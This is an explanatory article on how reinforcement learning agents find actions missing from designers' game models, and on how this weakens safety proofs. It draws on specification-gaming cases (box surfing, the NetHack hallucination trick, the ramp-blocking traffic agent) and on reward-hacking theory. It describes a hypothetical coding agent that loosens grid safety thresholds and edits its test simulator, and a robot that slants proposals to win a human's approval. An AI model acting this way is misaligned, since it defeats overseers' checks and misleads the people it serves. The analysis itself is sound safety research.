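# Learned strategies outside the designer's list of actions, and what they do to game-theoretic safety guarantees

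## Game models, action lists and safety guarantees

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. Some AI safety researchers use it to argue that a system will behave acceptably. They list the actions available to the system and the people around it, work out what each would choose in its own interest, and prove that the result is safe. The proof covers only the listed actions. AI systems that learn by trial and error often find others, and whether the guarantee still holds then depends on what those actions can do.

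### A shop with two doors

Take a shop with a front door and a back door, one guard and one thief. Each night the guard picks a door to watch and the thief picks a door to try. If they pick the same door, the guard gains a point and the thief loses one. If they pick different doors, the thief gains the point and the guard loses it. The guard's payoffs look like this:

| | Thief tries front | Thief tries back |
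|---|---|---|
| Guard watches front | +1 | −1 |
| Guard watches back | −1 | +1 |

This is a complete game. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game by its players, the strategies open to each player, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every outcome. A player's action set is the set of moves available to that player in the model, and here each set has two moves. A strategy is a rule for what a player does in each situation (people who work on learning systems call it a "policy"). A strategy that involves chance, such as tossing a coin every night, is called a mixed strategy. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

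A guard who always watches the front door will lose to any thief who notices. A guard who chooses a door by tossing a coin will be at the right one half the time, whichever door the thief tries, so the average payoff is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. No other strategy has a better worst case. Zero is therefore the guard's worst-case guarantee, the lowest average payoff over every possibility the model allows. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded game theory with a 1944 book, recommended choosing the strategy with the highest worst-case guarantee, which is called the minimax rule.

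If the thief tosses a coin as well, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies with that property is called a Nash equilibrium, after John Nash, who showed in 1950 that every finite game has at least one if players may randomize. The guard's floor holds against any thief, however skilled, while an equilibrium describes what happens when every player responds well to the others. A game may have several equilibria, so a designer who relies on a safe one must also explain why the players would end up there.

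Suppose the shop also has a window. A thief who climbs through it wins every night, so the guard's average falls from 0 to −1. The arithmetic above is still correct for a shop with only two doors.

A learning program finds the window by trying things. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a process in which an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy through repeated trials to increase its total long-run reward. An agent in the thief's place, rewarded for each successful entry, will do more of whatever got it in, whether or not the guard's table lists that action, because the learning procedure doesn't refer to the table.

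### Why a proof needs a list

A guarantee is a proved statement that the outcome is at least this safe, or this good, whenever certain stated assumptions hold. In a game it usually has the form

$$u(s, a) \ge v \quad \text{for every } a \in A,$$

where *s* is the strategy the designer has chosen, *u* is the designer's payoff, *v* is the floor, and *A* is the other player's action set. Without *A* the word "every" has no range and there is nothing to prove. Equilibrium claims need the list just as much, because "no player gains by deviating" means deviating to some other strategy in the model.

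*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a well-known study of when a robot would leave its off switch alone, gives the robot only three actions. The robot aims to do whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can carry out a plan without asking, propose the plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets the plan go ahead or presses the switch.

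Suppose the robot believes that the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because a rational human who knows her own interests stops the plan exactly when it would harm her. So waiting beats the best alternative by 4. The general theorem is that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other two actions, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could either help or harm her.

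The theorem compares waiting only with the two alternatives in the model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues meant the three actions as broad categories, and bypassing the human includes doing so "by whatever means". But some conduct fits these categories badly. For example, a robot could propose its plan and wait, but slant the proposal so that the human is sure to agree. If the robot is confident in its plan and doubts her judgement, this is worth as much to it as bypassing her, yet to an onlooker it would look as if the robot were asking her. The paper lists "adding more options" for the robot, and uncertainty in what the human knows about its plans, as questions for future work.

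More recent papers also fix the game first, and they have good reason to. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) models an AI as an adviser that cannot tell whether its advice reaches a defender or an attacker. Its theorems concern one-shot, two-player, zero-sum games, and the stated reason is that in those games one can define helpfulness and harmfulness precisely enough to prove something. *Safety Game* (2025), which presents a method for choosing what a language model answers, starts from this worst-case value:

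$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda}\ \ \frac{1}{\beta+1}\sum_i \pi_i M_i \;-\; \frac{\beta}{\beta+1}\,\lambda\Big(\sum_i \pi_i \Delta_i - T\Big)$$

Here π<sub>i</sub> is the probability of giving answer *i*, M<sub>i</sub> is its helpfulness, Δ<sub>i</sub> is its risk, T is the risk the designer tolerates, and β sets how cautious the system is. The other player controls only λ, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how often the penalty for risk applies, so "worst case" in this formula means the worst value of λ. That value is 1 if the average risk exceeds T and 0 if it falls below T. The paper describes its guarantees as conditional because they also assume a limit on the error in the helpfulness and risk scores.

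Graber (2026), in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, separates the game from its players more sharply. A mean field game describes a large population of interchangeable agents, each responding to an aggregate of what the rest do. Graber proves that under a certain condition on the environment, no agent attacks, whatever the values of the parameters that describe the agents. This is useful because nobody has to find out what the agents want, but Graber notes that "one has to know what they are playing." The result still holds in several richer versions of the environment, including one in which the agents discover a capability for themselves, but the modeller wrote that capability into the game.

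An economist might object that game models aren't meant to match the physical world. Rubinstein (1991) took roughly this view in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, arguing that a good model describes the relevant factors as the decision makers perceive them, and that these need not represent the physical rules. That seems right for explaining how people bargain, since a move that occurs to nobody plays no part in the bargaining. But a safety proof uses a model for a different purpose. The thief is a decision maker as well as the guard, so once a learning thief has found the window, the model should include it even by Rubinstein's standard.

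A *listed action* is a move that the designer wrote into the model. The *implemented action set* is everything that the software, hardware and surroundings let the agent do, whether or not the designer intended it. An *unlisted action* is a move that the agent can make but the model omits. If a designer has proved safety for the listed actions, what follows when the agent also has unlisted ones? The UK government's AI Security Institute includes a version of this question in its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*.

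### Three kinds of unexpected strategy

People call an AI system's behaviour unexpected in at least three cases, and only two of them cause problems for a correct proof.

#### A surprising strategy made of listed actions

The standard example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones. Google DeepMind trained its program AlphaGo on thousands of games between experts, then used reinforcement learning to improve it through games against different versions of itself. One neural network selected moves, and another predicted the winner. In 2016 AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals, and surprised spectators with move 37 of the second game.

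The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing one. Players learn to make it on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo made it on the fifth. In an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalls that some Go players thought the operator had misplaced the stone. AlphaGo won the game. Fan Hui, a professional player, says in a text published by Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance of a player choosing that move.

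Move 37 placed a stone on an empty point, a legal move that any faithful model of Go includes, even though it fell outside the experts' idea of how people play. A proof that covered all legal moves would have covered it.

No one has produced such a proof for Go on the full board because the game is too large, but smaller games have them. In 2007 a Canadian team solved checkers, and its program, according to CBS News' *Canadian Researchers "Solve" Checkers*, "can achieve at least a draw against any opponent". Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, reports a computer proof that Othello also ends in a draw under perfect play. Othello has around 10<sup>28</sup> possible positions, but the search did not need to visit them all, because on the program's own turns it only had to find one move that preserves the draw. On the opponent's turns it had to find an answer to every legal move, including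 those no expert would consider, so even an opponent as inventive as AlphaGo could not beat a program that follows the proof.

This protection holds only if the list is complete. A designer might keep the calculation manageable by modeling only the moves that strong human players make more than once in a thousand games. Move 37 would then be an unlisted action, going by Fan Hui's figure, even though it is still legal and just as strong.

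#### An action that the environment permits and the designer did not list

The window is one such case, because it was always part of the shop but was missing from the guard's table. Software also allows actions that its designers didn't list. Dharna and colleagues point out that human players keep to many rules out of common sense or familiarity with a game, while an AI agent is "bound only by what is actually implemented". In one simulated game of hide-and-seek, for instance, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, which the physics engine allowed but the designers had never intended.

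Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute such cases to a "failure of abstraction", in which the designer's simplified picture of the environment is wrong somewhere and the agent can exploit the error. They add that often nobody made the false assumption explicitly, because the detail never occurred to the designer. This makes the problem hard to fix by asking designers to state their assumptions.

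In Othello, for example, the rules allow a stone only where it flips at least one of the opponent's. If a game server accepted stones anywhere because of a bug, Takizawa's program could lose. The proof would still be valid, because it applies to the game as defined by the rules.

#### An action on something outside the modelled environment

An agent can use or change something that the game model leaves out entirely. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best designs found so far, searched for switch settings on a circuit board that would produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. The experimenters had deliberately withheld capacitors, the components that normally set the timing. The algorithm found a circuit that scored almost perfectly but was not a stable oscillator. It used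 the board's printed tracks as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. Even a very detailed model of the board would not have included those computers.

The modelled environment also usually leaves out whatever defines the task. Krakovna and colleagues note that designers commonly assume the agent's actions cannot affect the task specification. This assumption holds in a sealed-off simulator, but in the real world a reward function is stored on a computer and preferences are held by a person, and an agent may be able to influence either. In their hypothetical example, a traffic system could satisfy its users by giving good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Every instruction the system displays might be on the designer's list of actions, but the model omits the effect of those instructions on what users want. A proof based on the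 model therefore doesn't cover that effect, just as it wouldn't cover an action missing from the list.

A correct proof covers neither the window nor the radio waves, but the two cases differ in how well a designer could fix the model. A simulator is a finite piece of software, so someone could in principle search its code for missing moves. A working machine's surroundings aren't bounded in this way, so its action set is open, meaning that nobody can list it in full in advance. The distinction isn't sharp, because it depends on where the designer stopped modelling. For example, how to classify a security hole in the traffic system's routing software depends on whether the model included that software.

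#### Specification gaming

All three kinds of surprise can occur together with *specification gaming*, also known as reward hacking, which Krakovna and colleagues define as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over. This required no unlisted movement. The payoffs were wrong, so a guarantee stated in those payoffs would have been worthless even with a complete list of actions. In the example of the thief at the window, by contrast, the payoffs in the guard's table describe what both players want quite accurately, but the table has no column for the window.

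## How learning finds strategies nobody listed

A reinforcement learning agent begins with a policy that gives each available move some probability. Training adjusts those probabilities after each reward, often millions of times.

### How one success changes a policy

Suppose a learning thief visits the shop with two doors and a window. At first its program tries each door on 49.5% of nights and the window on 1%, while the guard tosses a coin to decide which door to watch. A simple learning rule called REINFORCE keeps a score *h* for each move and makes the move's probability proportional to e<sup>h</sup>. After each night it changes every score:

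$$h_x \leftarrow h_x + \eta\, r\,\big(\mathbf{1}[x=a] - p_x\big)$$

Here *a* is the move the thief made, *r* is the reward (+1 or −1), p<sub>x</sub> is the probability of move *x* before the update, and η is the step size. **1**[x = a] equals 1 for the move the thief made and 0 for the others.

With η = 1, a successful night at the window raises the window's score by 0.99 and lowers each door's score by 0.495. That lifts the window's probability from 1% to about 4.3%. A successful night at a door raises that door's score by the same rule, but the guard catches the thief there half the time, and on average the failures cancel the successes. The thief always succeeds at the window, so its probability tends to keep rising.

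The rule uses only the move, its probability and the reward, so it doesn't depend on the guard's table. To make training avoid the window, a designer would have to think of the window first and then penalize or block its use.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes optimization in similarly general terms, as a search that produces a sequence of policies and tends to move towards higher reward. Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about the search's path, because researchers don't understand deep reinforcement learning well and its results vary a lot from run to run. A designer therefore can't rely on the search to miss a move that would increase reward.

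The rule has one firm limit, since the agent never tries a move whose probability is exactly zero. If the thief's program could only output "front" or "back", it would never find the window. But most learning agents don't choose from a list like that.

### Small actions and large moves

Designers usually think of moves like "merge onto the highway" or "answer the question". The agent's software works with smaller units, such as forces, keystrokes or tokens (the short pieces of text a language model produces one at a time). Learning searches over sequences of these units and keeps any sequence that earns reward in the environment as built.

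Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river. At each step, an agent chooses among 18 actions, all of them ordinary movements or shots. They rewarded the agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulator kept running, which earned a high reward. The designers' list of 18 actions did not include freezing the plane.

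Nobody could have found that move by reading through the possibilities, because ten steps with 18 actions allow about 3.6 trillion sequences. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 10<sup>100</sup> sequences of 20 tokens, including polite answers, emails and commands that delete files. A game model that gives the system two actions, "answer" and "refuse", counts nearly all of these sequences as the same action.

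A proof that covers every sequence of button presses can still fail to account for the bug, because it also needs a model of what each sequence does. A designer who didn't know about the bug would have got that model wrong. The low-level list leaves out no actions, but the designer is now mistaken about the consequences of a listed one.

### What widens the search

Competition between learners makes new strategies more valuable. While the window works every night, the thief gains nothing extra from a roof hatch. If the guard also learns, and watches the two doors and the window equally often, the thief's average payoff falls from 1 to ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓. A hatch that nobody watches would bring it back to 1. If the thief finds the hatch, the guard has a reason to change strategy again.

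Programs that train against themselves go through this cycle automatically. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver says self-play keeps whatever works against the current version of the program and accumulates millions of "micro discoveries". AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, trained this way for 40 days. It found the standard corner openings that human players had developed over centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Those openings all used legal Go moves, but in a simulator with faulty physics, the same process can find and keep moves that depend on the faults, as happened in the hide-and-seek experiments.

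Some training methods also reward the agent for trying unfamiliar things. A common exploration bonus adds a reward proportional to 1/√*n* for an action the agent has tried *n* times in a given situation, so an action tried once earns a bonus a hundred times larger than one tried 10,000 times. An older method, R-Max, treats any action it has too little experience with as if it earned the maximum possible reward. Designers use these methods because agents otherwise settle too early on mediocre strategies. But the situations an agent has rarely visited are often those the designer has rarely tested, so the bonus steers the agent towards the situations where surprises are most likely.

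Pretrained language models widen the search in a different way, by making useful but complicated moves likely from the start. A program pressing keys at random on a 50-key keyboard would type one particular 20-character command about once in 10<sup>34</sup> attempts, so in practice there would never be a success to reinforce. A model trained on text full of such commands might produce the right one once in a thousand attempts, and reinforcement can then make it more frequent. The same text also covers how people cheat on tests, flatter their superiors and win arguments. The designer didn't select this knowledge item by item and may not know that the model has it.

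Dharna and colleagues conclude from case studies that models pretrained on internet-scale data can "supercharge" the failures seen in earlier systems. The case studies are anecdotes, so they are good evidence that this happens but weak evidence of how often.

### When a proxy reward is safe from hacking

The thief's reward matched what the thief's employer wanted. More often designers reward a proxy, something easier to measure than what they care about, and the search then finds whatever raises the proxy. Skalse and colleagues asked when this could make things worse. Let J<sub>1</sub>(π) be the average total true reward of a policy π, and J<sub>2</sub>(π) its average total proxy reward. The two reward functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

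$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In that case, switching from π′ to π improves the proxy but harms what the designer cares about. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

The theorem concerns environments with finitely many states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and policies that choose using only the current state. Over the set of all such policies, including those that randomize, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank the policies in the same order. A proxy that simplifies the true reward is therefore hackable unless it gives every policy the same value. Leaving out bad policies doesn't help, because the result also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best.

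For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small error in their conditions, which required only two policies that behave differently. With exactly two policies and a true reward that distinguishes them, any proxy that isn't constant either ranks them the same way, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, or the opposite way, which makes it hackable. The corrected version requires that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on one line.

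A small example, similar to one in the 2022 paper, shows why the size of the set matters. A household robot makes a single choice among three policies:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: clean the whole house | 10 | 10 |
| B: clean only the kitchen | 6 | 0 |
| C: clean nothing | 0 | 0 |

The proxy gives B and C the same reward, but it never reverses a ranking, so it is unhackable on these three policies. If the robot can randomize, it can also use a policy that picks A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time. This mixture has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1, while B has a true reward of 6 and a proxy reward of 0. Switching from B to the mixture therefore raises the robot's proxy reward but leaves the house dirtier on average.

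With only three policies, a proxy has to rank three pairs correctly. Once every mixture of them is available, there are infinitely many pairs, and ranking them correctly depends on how much better each policy is as well as which is better. A proxy that scores A above C then ranks every pair correctly only if it places B exactly six tenths of the way from C to A, which makes it the true reward in different units.

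The proxy's safety also depends on nobody having missed a policy. If the robot can sweep the dirt under a rug, for a proxy reward of 12 and a true reward of −2, the original table no longer shows that the proxy is safe. Adding policies can create hackable pairs but never remove them. The theorem for finite sets is also of limited practical help because its proof builds the safe proxy from the true reward, which the designer usually can't write down.

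Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts cases in which a policy with a low proxy reward would have a very high true reward, even if training would never find that policy. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also calls the definition too restrictive, and argues that a better one would separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the designer's goal. These objections seem right about the risk in a typical case, but they don't restore the guarantee.

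### Capability and hacking in experiments

Pan and colleagues tested whether more capable agents exploit faulty proxies more. Besides Riverraid, they used simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose treatment, and wrote nine faulty proxies for the four settings. They trained agents on the proxies and then measured the true reward. They also varied what they call optimization power, the effective range of policies an agent can search, which depends on the size of the neural network, the length of training, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations.

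In five of the nine cases, the agents ended up with a low true reward. In four of those five, the researchers saw a sudden change in behaviour as the network grew. One of these involved cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars they controlled merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped those cars on the ramp, which can raise the average speed. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If merging slows all of them to 27 metres per second, the average is 27. If the ramp car stays put and the others travel at 30, the average is 28.5, even though the ramp car never completes its commute. The agent's only action was to set a car's acceleration, and "block the ramp" emerged from a series of such settings.

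The researchers also varied the action set in the traffic simulation by rounding each acceleration to a coarser or finer scale. Finer control lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward roughly constant. This is small but direct evidence that giving an agent more actions can hurt the designer even when the agent's score barely changes.

Greater capability didn't always do harm. In Riverraid, larger networks generally flew better and did well on both measures, apart from the agents that found the bug. The experiments are also old by the standards of the field. They used networks trained for a single task and proxies designed to be faulty, so we can't infer much from five out of nine about how often proxies fail in ordinary use.

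More recent theory supports the mechanism. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers language models trained on human preferences, and writes the learned reward as

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s,$$

where *q* is how acceptable an answer really is, *s* is an irrelevant feature that the preference data happened to reward, and α measures how well the reward tracks acceptability. Take α = 0.7 and two answers that the model gives equally often. A plain answer is acceptable to 80% of users and has *s* = 0, so it scores 0.56. A confident-sounding one is acceptable to 50% and has *s* = 1, so it scores 0.65. Training moves the model towards the second answer, and average acceptability falls from 65% towards 50%.

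*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory from wrong rewards to wrong predictions. Many agents train inside a model of the world, and the model may rank two policies one way while reality ranks them the other way. The paper proves that this happens for any two models that rank policies differently, as long as neither makes all policies equally good and the policy set includes enough randomized policies. It also gives a limit within which large reversals cannot occur. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, let ε be the size of reversal the designer will tolerate, and let δ be the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities for any single action. The guarantee holds for planning horizons up to

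$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this gives 11 steps. But δ is the worst error over all states and actions. If the designer's model treats the window as a solid wall when the thief can always climb through it, then δ = 1 and the guaranteed horizon shrinks to two steps, however accurate the model is elsewhere. The two papers explain how Pan and colleagues' trend could arise, but they don't show that it holds for newer systems, because neither measures how often more capable agents reach the harmful policies.

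### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a maximally capable agent, which knows its environment and chooses the policy that maximizes a fixed proxy. The proxy is *consequentialist*, meaning that it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent produced them, so an unlisted action scores the same as a listed one that produces the same outcome.

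The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best result the designer can expect from a policy that contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot running an untrained network falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second is the best result the designer can expect from an agent that skilfully maximizes a reward function unrelated to those wishes. Marklund and colleagues consider cases where the second baseline is far lower, since a capable robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to suit it. Catastrophe means performance below a chosen threshold between the two baselines.

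Their main theorem gives a minimum amount of information that the proxy *r̂* must contain about the true reward *r\** if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, v\big)$$

V<sup>†</sup> is the threshold, and *v* is a number slightly above the lower baseline. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are and grows as *v* approaches zero. For each outcome, take the probability that a capable agent would bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face; *p* is the highest of these averages. The factor 1/*p* appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to identify enough safe outcomes that at least one is likely to be achievable.

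If V<sup>†</sup> = 0.5 and *v* = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 4 billion bits, or that many yes-or-no judgements from the designer. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger quantities for an agent that maintains a company's software. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

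The result depends on strong assumptions. The designer must fix the proxy before the agent learns about the environment, and the agent must maximize that proxy perfectly. The true reward must be independent of which outcomes are attainable. The rewards of different outcomes must also be independent of each other, so that finding out one blackout is bad reveals nothing about another, which isn't true of real preferences.

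A second theorem relaxes the last assumption by sorting outcomes into groups with equal rewards, so that a judgement about one outcome applies to its whole group but not to other groups. The paper argues that the bound stays large because, if similar outcomes are equally attainable in a predictable environment, a group is no easier to reach than any of its members. This is doubtful for broad groups such as "the power grid runs as it did yesterday", which an agent could bring about in almost any environment by doing nothing. One such group pushes *p* close to 1, which leaves only D in the bound.

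In the paper's most concrete example, a coding agent manages software for an energy grid, and its proxy rewards few outages and good results in periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. A designer could forbid either move after seeing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude beforehand.

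They also prove that weaker optimization can help. If a penalty of the right strength keeps the agent's behaviour close to uninformed policies, and some of those policies are better than others, then some proxy makes the agent more useful than an uninformed one, no matter how few bits the designer can supply. Quantilizers are restrained in a similar way, since they choose at random among the better options instead of taking the best.

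According to the paper's abstract, its results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce. But the systems trained with those methods may not be the kind of agent the theorem describes. Developers often stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters, which does not explicitly maximize anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a system is safe and whether it might still act as if it were maximizing an objective.

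## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents, alone and against each other

Most of the cases below come from *AI Finds A Way*, in which Dharna and colleagues present 26 stories of learning programs that did something nobody expected, drawn from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new accounts from people who ran the experiments, and the other ten come from interviews, blog posts and papers. The collection dates from August 2026, but the experiments described here took place between 2002 and 2024, mostly with programs far smaller than today's.

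### What a collection of anecdotes can show

Dharna and colleagues posted a call for stories in which AI "acted in a way that surprised its creators", and wrote to researchers who had told them good stories before. They did not ask about experiments in which the agent did what its designers expected, so their 26 cases can't show how often agents surprise their designers. The list of about 60 examples that Krakovna and colleagues had gathered by April 2020 has the same limitation. If such a list grows, agents may have become more inventive, or more people may have learned where to report examples.

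But a designer's model also contains claims that something cannot happen, and a single well-documented case can refute such a claim. The collection leaves out most experiments that researchers staged to see whether an AI model would misbehave. In nearly all the cases it includes, the researchers were working on something else when the surprise occurred.

### Actions that the environment permitted

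The humanoid walker is a standard test in simulated robotics in which a program controls the joints of a roughly human-shaped body to move it forward as fast as possible. The simulator normally ends a trial when the torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time and keeps the thrashing after a fall from cancelling out the reward for earlier good steps.

In 2024 Sumeet Batra and his colleagues removed the height rule. Their algorithm looked for many different gaits instead of a single fast one, and it sorted them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The researchers assumed that 0 was unreachable because the robot would need its feet to walk. But, as they told Dharna and colleagues, the robot immediately fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, so both feet scored close to 0.

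The robot's joints worked as before. The height rule had prevented some of the movements they could make, so the claim "this robot always uses its feet" would have been true in the usual benchmark and false without the rule. Nobody had written the rule as a safety measure, but it still limited the robot's action set. In 2015 an evolutionary algorithm had already found that a six-legged robot could flip upside down and move without touching its feet to the ground.

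David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) met a similar problem in a learned imitation of the video game Doom. They trained one neural network to compress each frame and another to predict what would come next. They then trained a small controller to play inside those predictions, which can take much less computation than running a real game. This saves effort only if the controller's skill carries over to the original game.

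In some of the early experiments, the controller scored highly by moving in ways that kept the monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it, which is impossible in the real Doom. The controller could also read the predictor's internal state, which a human player never sees, and this made the predictor's errors easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that such a policy looks good in the learned model but fails in the actual game, usually because it visits situations unlike those in the training data. A test of average prediction accuracy wouldn't reveal the danger, because the controller's strategy leads it to the situations where the predictions are worst.

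An exploit can also remain unused in an environment until a more capable agent finds it. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained agents on NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, to reach a character called the Oracle, who is located between levels 4 and 9. To help the agents explore, the researchers added a reward based on a language model's assessment of progress. The agents reached an unprecedented success rate of 40%.

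When the researchers looked at the games, they found that the agent was staying on level 1. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it, ate it and began to hallucinate. To a hallucinating player, every monster looks like a different random monster at each step, so eventually one looked like the Oracle. The program that checked for success registered an Oracle next to the player and gave the reward. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick. The researchers suspect that the language model's guidance led their agent to explore more deeply. If so, the earlier experiments were poor evidence that the environment was sound.

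### Hide-and-seek

The seekers that learned to ride on boxes come from an OpenAI experiment that is much better documented than most of these cases. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders received +1 at every step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite, and neither team was rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps.

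The agents could push themselves around, grab a nearby object, or lock an object in place so that only their own team could unlock it. From these three types of action they developed six successive strategies. The numbers of games below are approximate. The last number comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019), which also puts box surfing slightly later, at almost 390 million games.

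| Strategy | Team | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Building forts from boxes and walls | Hiders | 25 million |
| Climbing into the forts with ramps | Seekers | 100 million |
| Moving the ramps to the edge and locking them | Hiders | 110 million |
| Riding boxes to the forts ("box surfing") | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking every box before building | Hiders | 458 million |

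Baker and colleagues thought that locking the ramps would be the final stage, because it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. About 270 million games later, the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. The simulator let an agent apply force to itself even when it was off the ground, so an agent standing on a box could grab it, push itself forward and carry the box along. Pushing and grabbing were both listed actions, but nobody had thought of using them together off the ground.

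During those 270 million games, the seekers had a better reply available but had not yet found it. Neither team was finding a better reply to the other, so an observer could easily have concluded that they had reached an equilibrium.

The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes in response, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time before locking them all. A designer who knows how to block an unlisted action may face the same difficulty, since the block has to be feasible every time.

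Box surfing was one of several exploits. In the first versions the arena had no edge, and Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards behind it forever. In response, the designers added walls around the space and a 10-point penalty for leaving an 18-metre square. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way, but according to Packt Hub, a technology site that summarized the experiment, endless running occurred only in rare cases.

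The agents still found unintended strategies after the changes to the arena. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall, permanently out of the seekers' reach. According to Packt Hub, the seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI writes in its post on the project that agents "quite often" exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways.

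In a variant of the game, Baker and colleagues placed 50 pieces of food in the arena, rewarded the seekers for collecting them and penalized the hiders for each piece lost. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation period to shove the seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes. The rules kept the seekers from moving themselves during this period but still allowed the hiders to move them.

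In this first version, hiders lost points for standing near the outer wall once the preparation period was over. The strategy appeared after about 70 billion steps of experience, compared with half as many without the penalty and twice as many when the researchers applied it throughout the game. In that last case, the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box as a pole to push the seekers away. The penalty changed the strategy's timing and form, but the strategy appeared in every setting they tried. The researchers weren't trying to eliminate it, so this didn't test how well a determined designer could have done.

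The training set-up also affected how many strategies the designers saw. All six stages appeared in the full environment, where walls, team sizes and boxes were random. Only four appeared without walls, and only two without walls and with one agent on each side. In some of these simpler versions, the hiders went back to running away behind boxes. When training used too little data for each update, the agents never learned to lock the ramps. A designer who tested the agents only in the simplest version would have listed two strategies and missed the rest.

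Baker and colleagues concede that the agents probably won't get beyond six strategies, because the environment offers limited possibilities. They may well be right, but they had earlier expected the fourth strategy to be the last.

### Help from outside the modelled environment

Hide-and-seek agents could exploit only what was in the simulator, but the evolved circuit that became a radio receiver depended on computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Bird and Layzell's scoring rule helps explain how the search found this circuit. It rewarded any measurable output, closeness to the target frequency, and a steady rhythm. Rewarding any output was meant to give the search an easy start, since even random noise scored some points and later designs could refine it.

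The rule measured steadiness over a sample of two milliseconds, only 50 cycles at the target frequency. Radio waves from the nearby computers were stable enough over that interval to score well. The researchers discovered the problem when they saw the output frequency jumping around on an oscilloscope.

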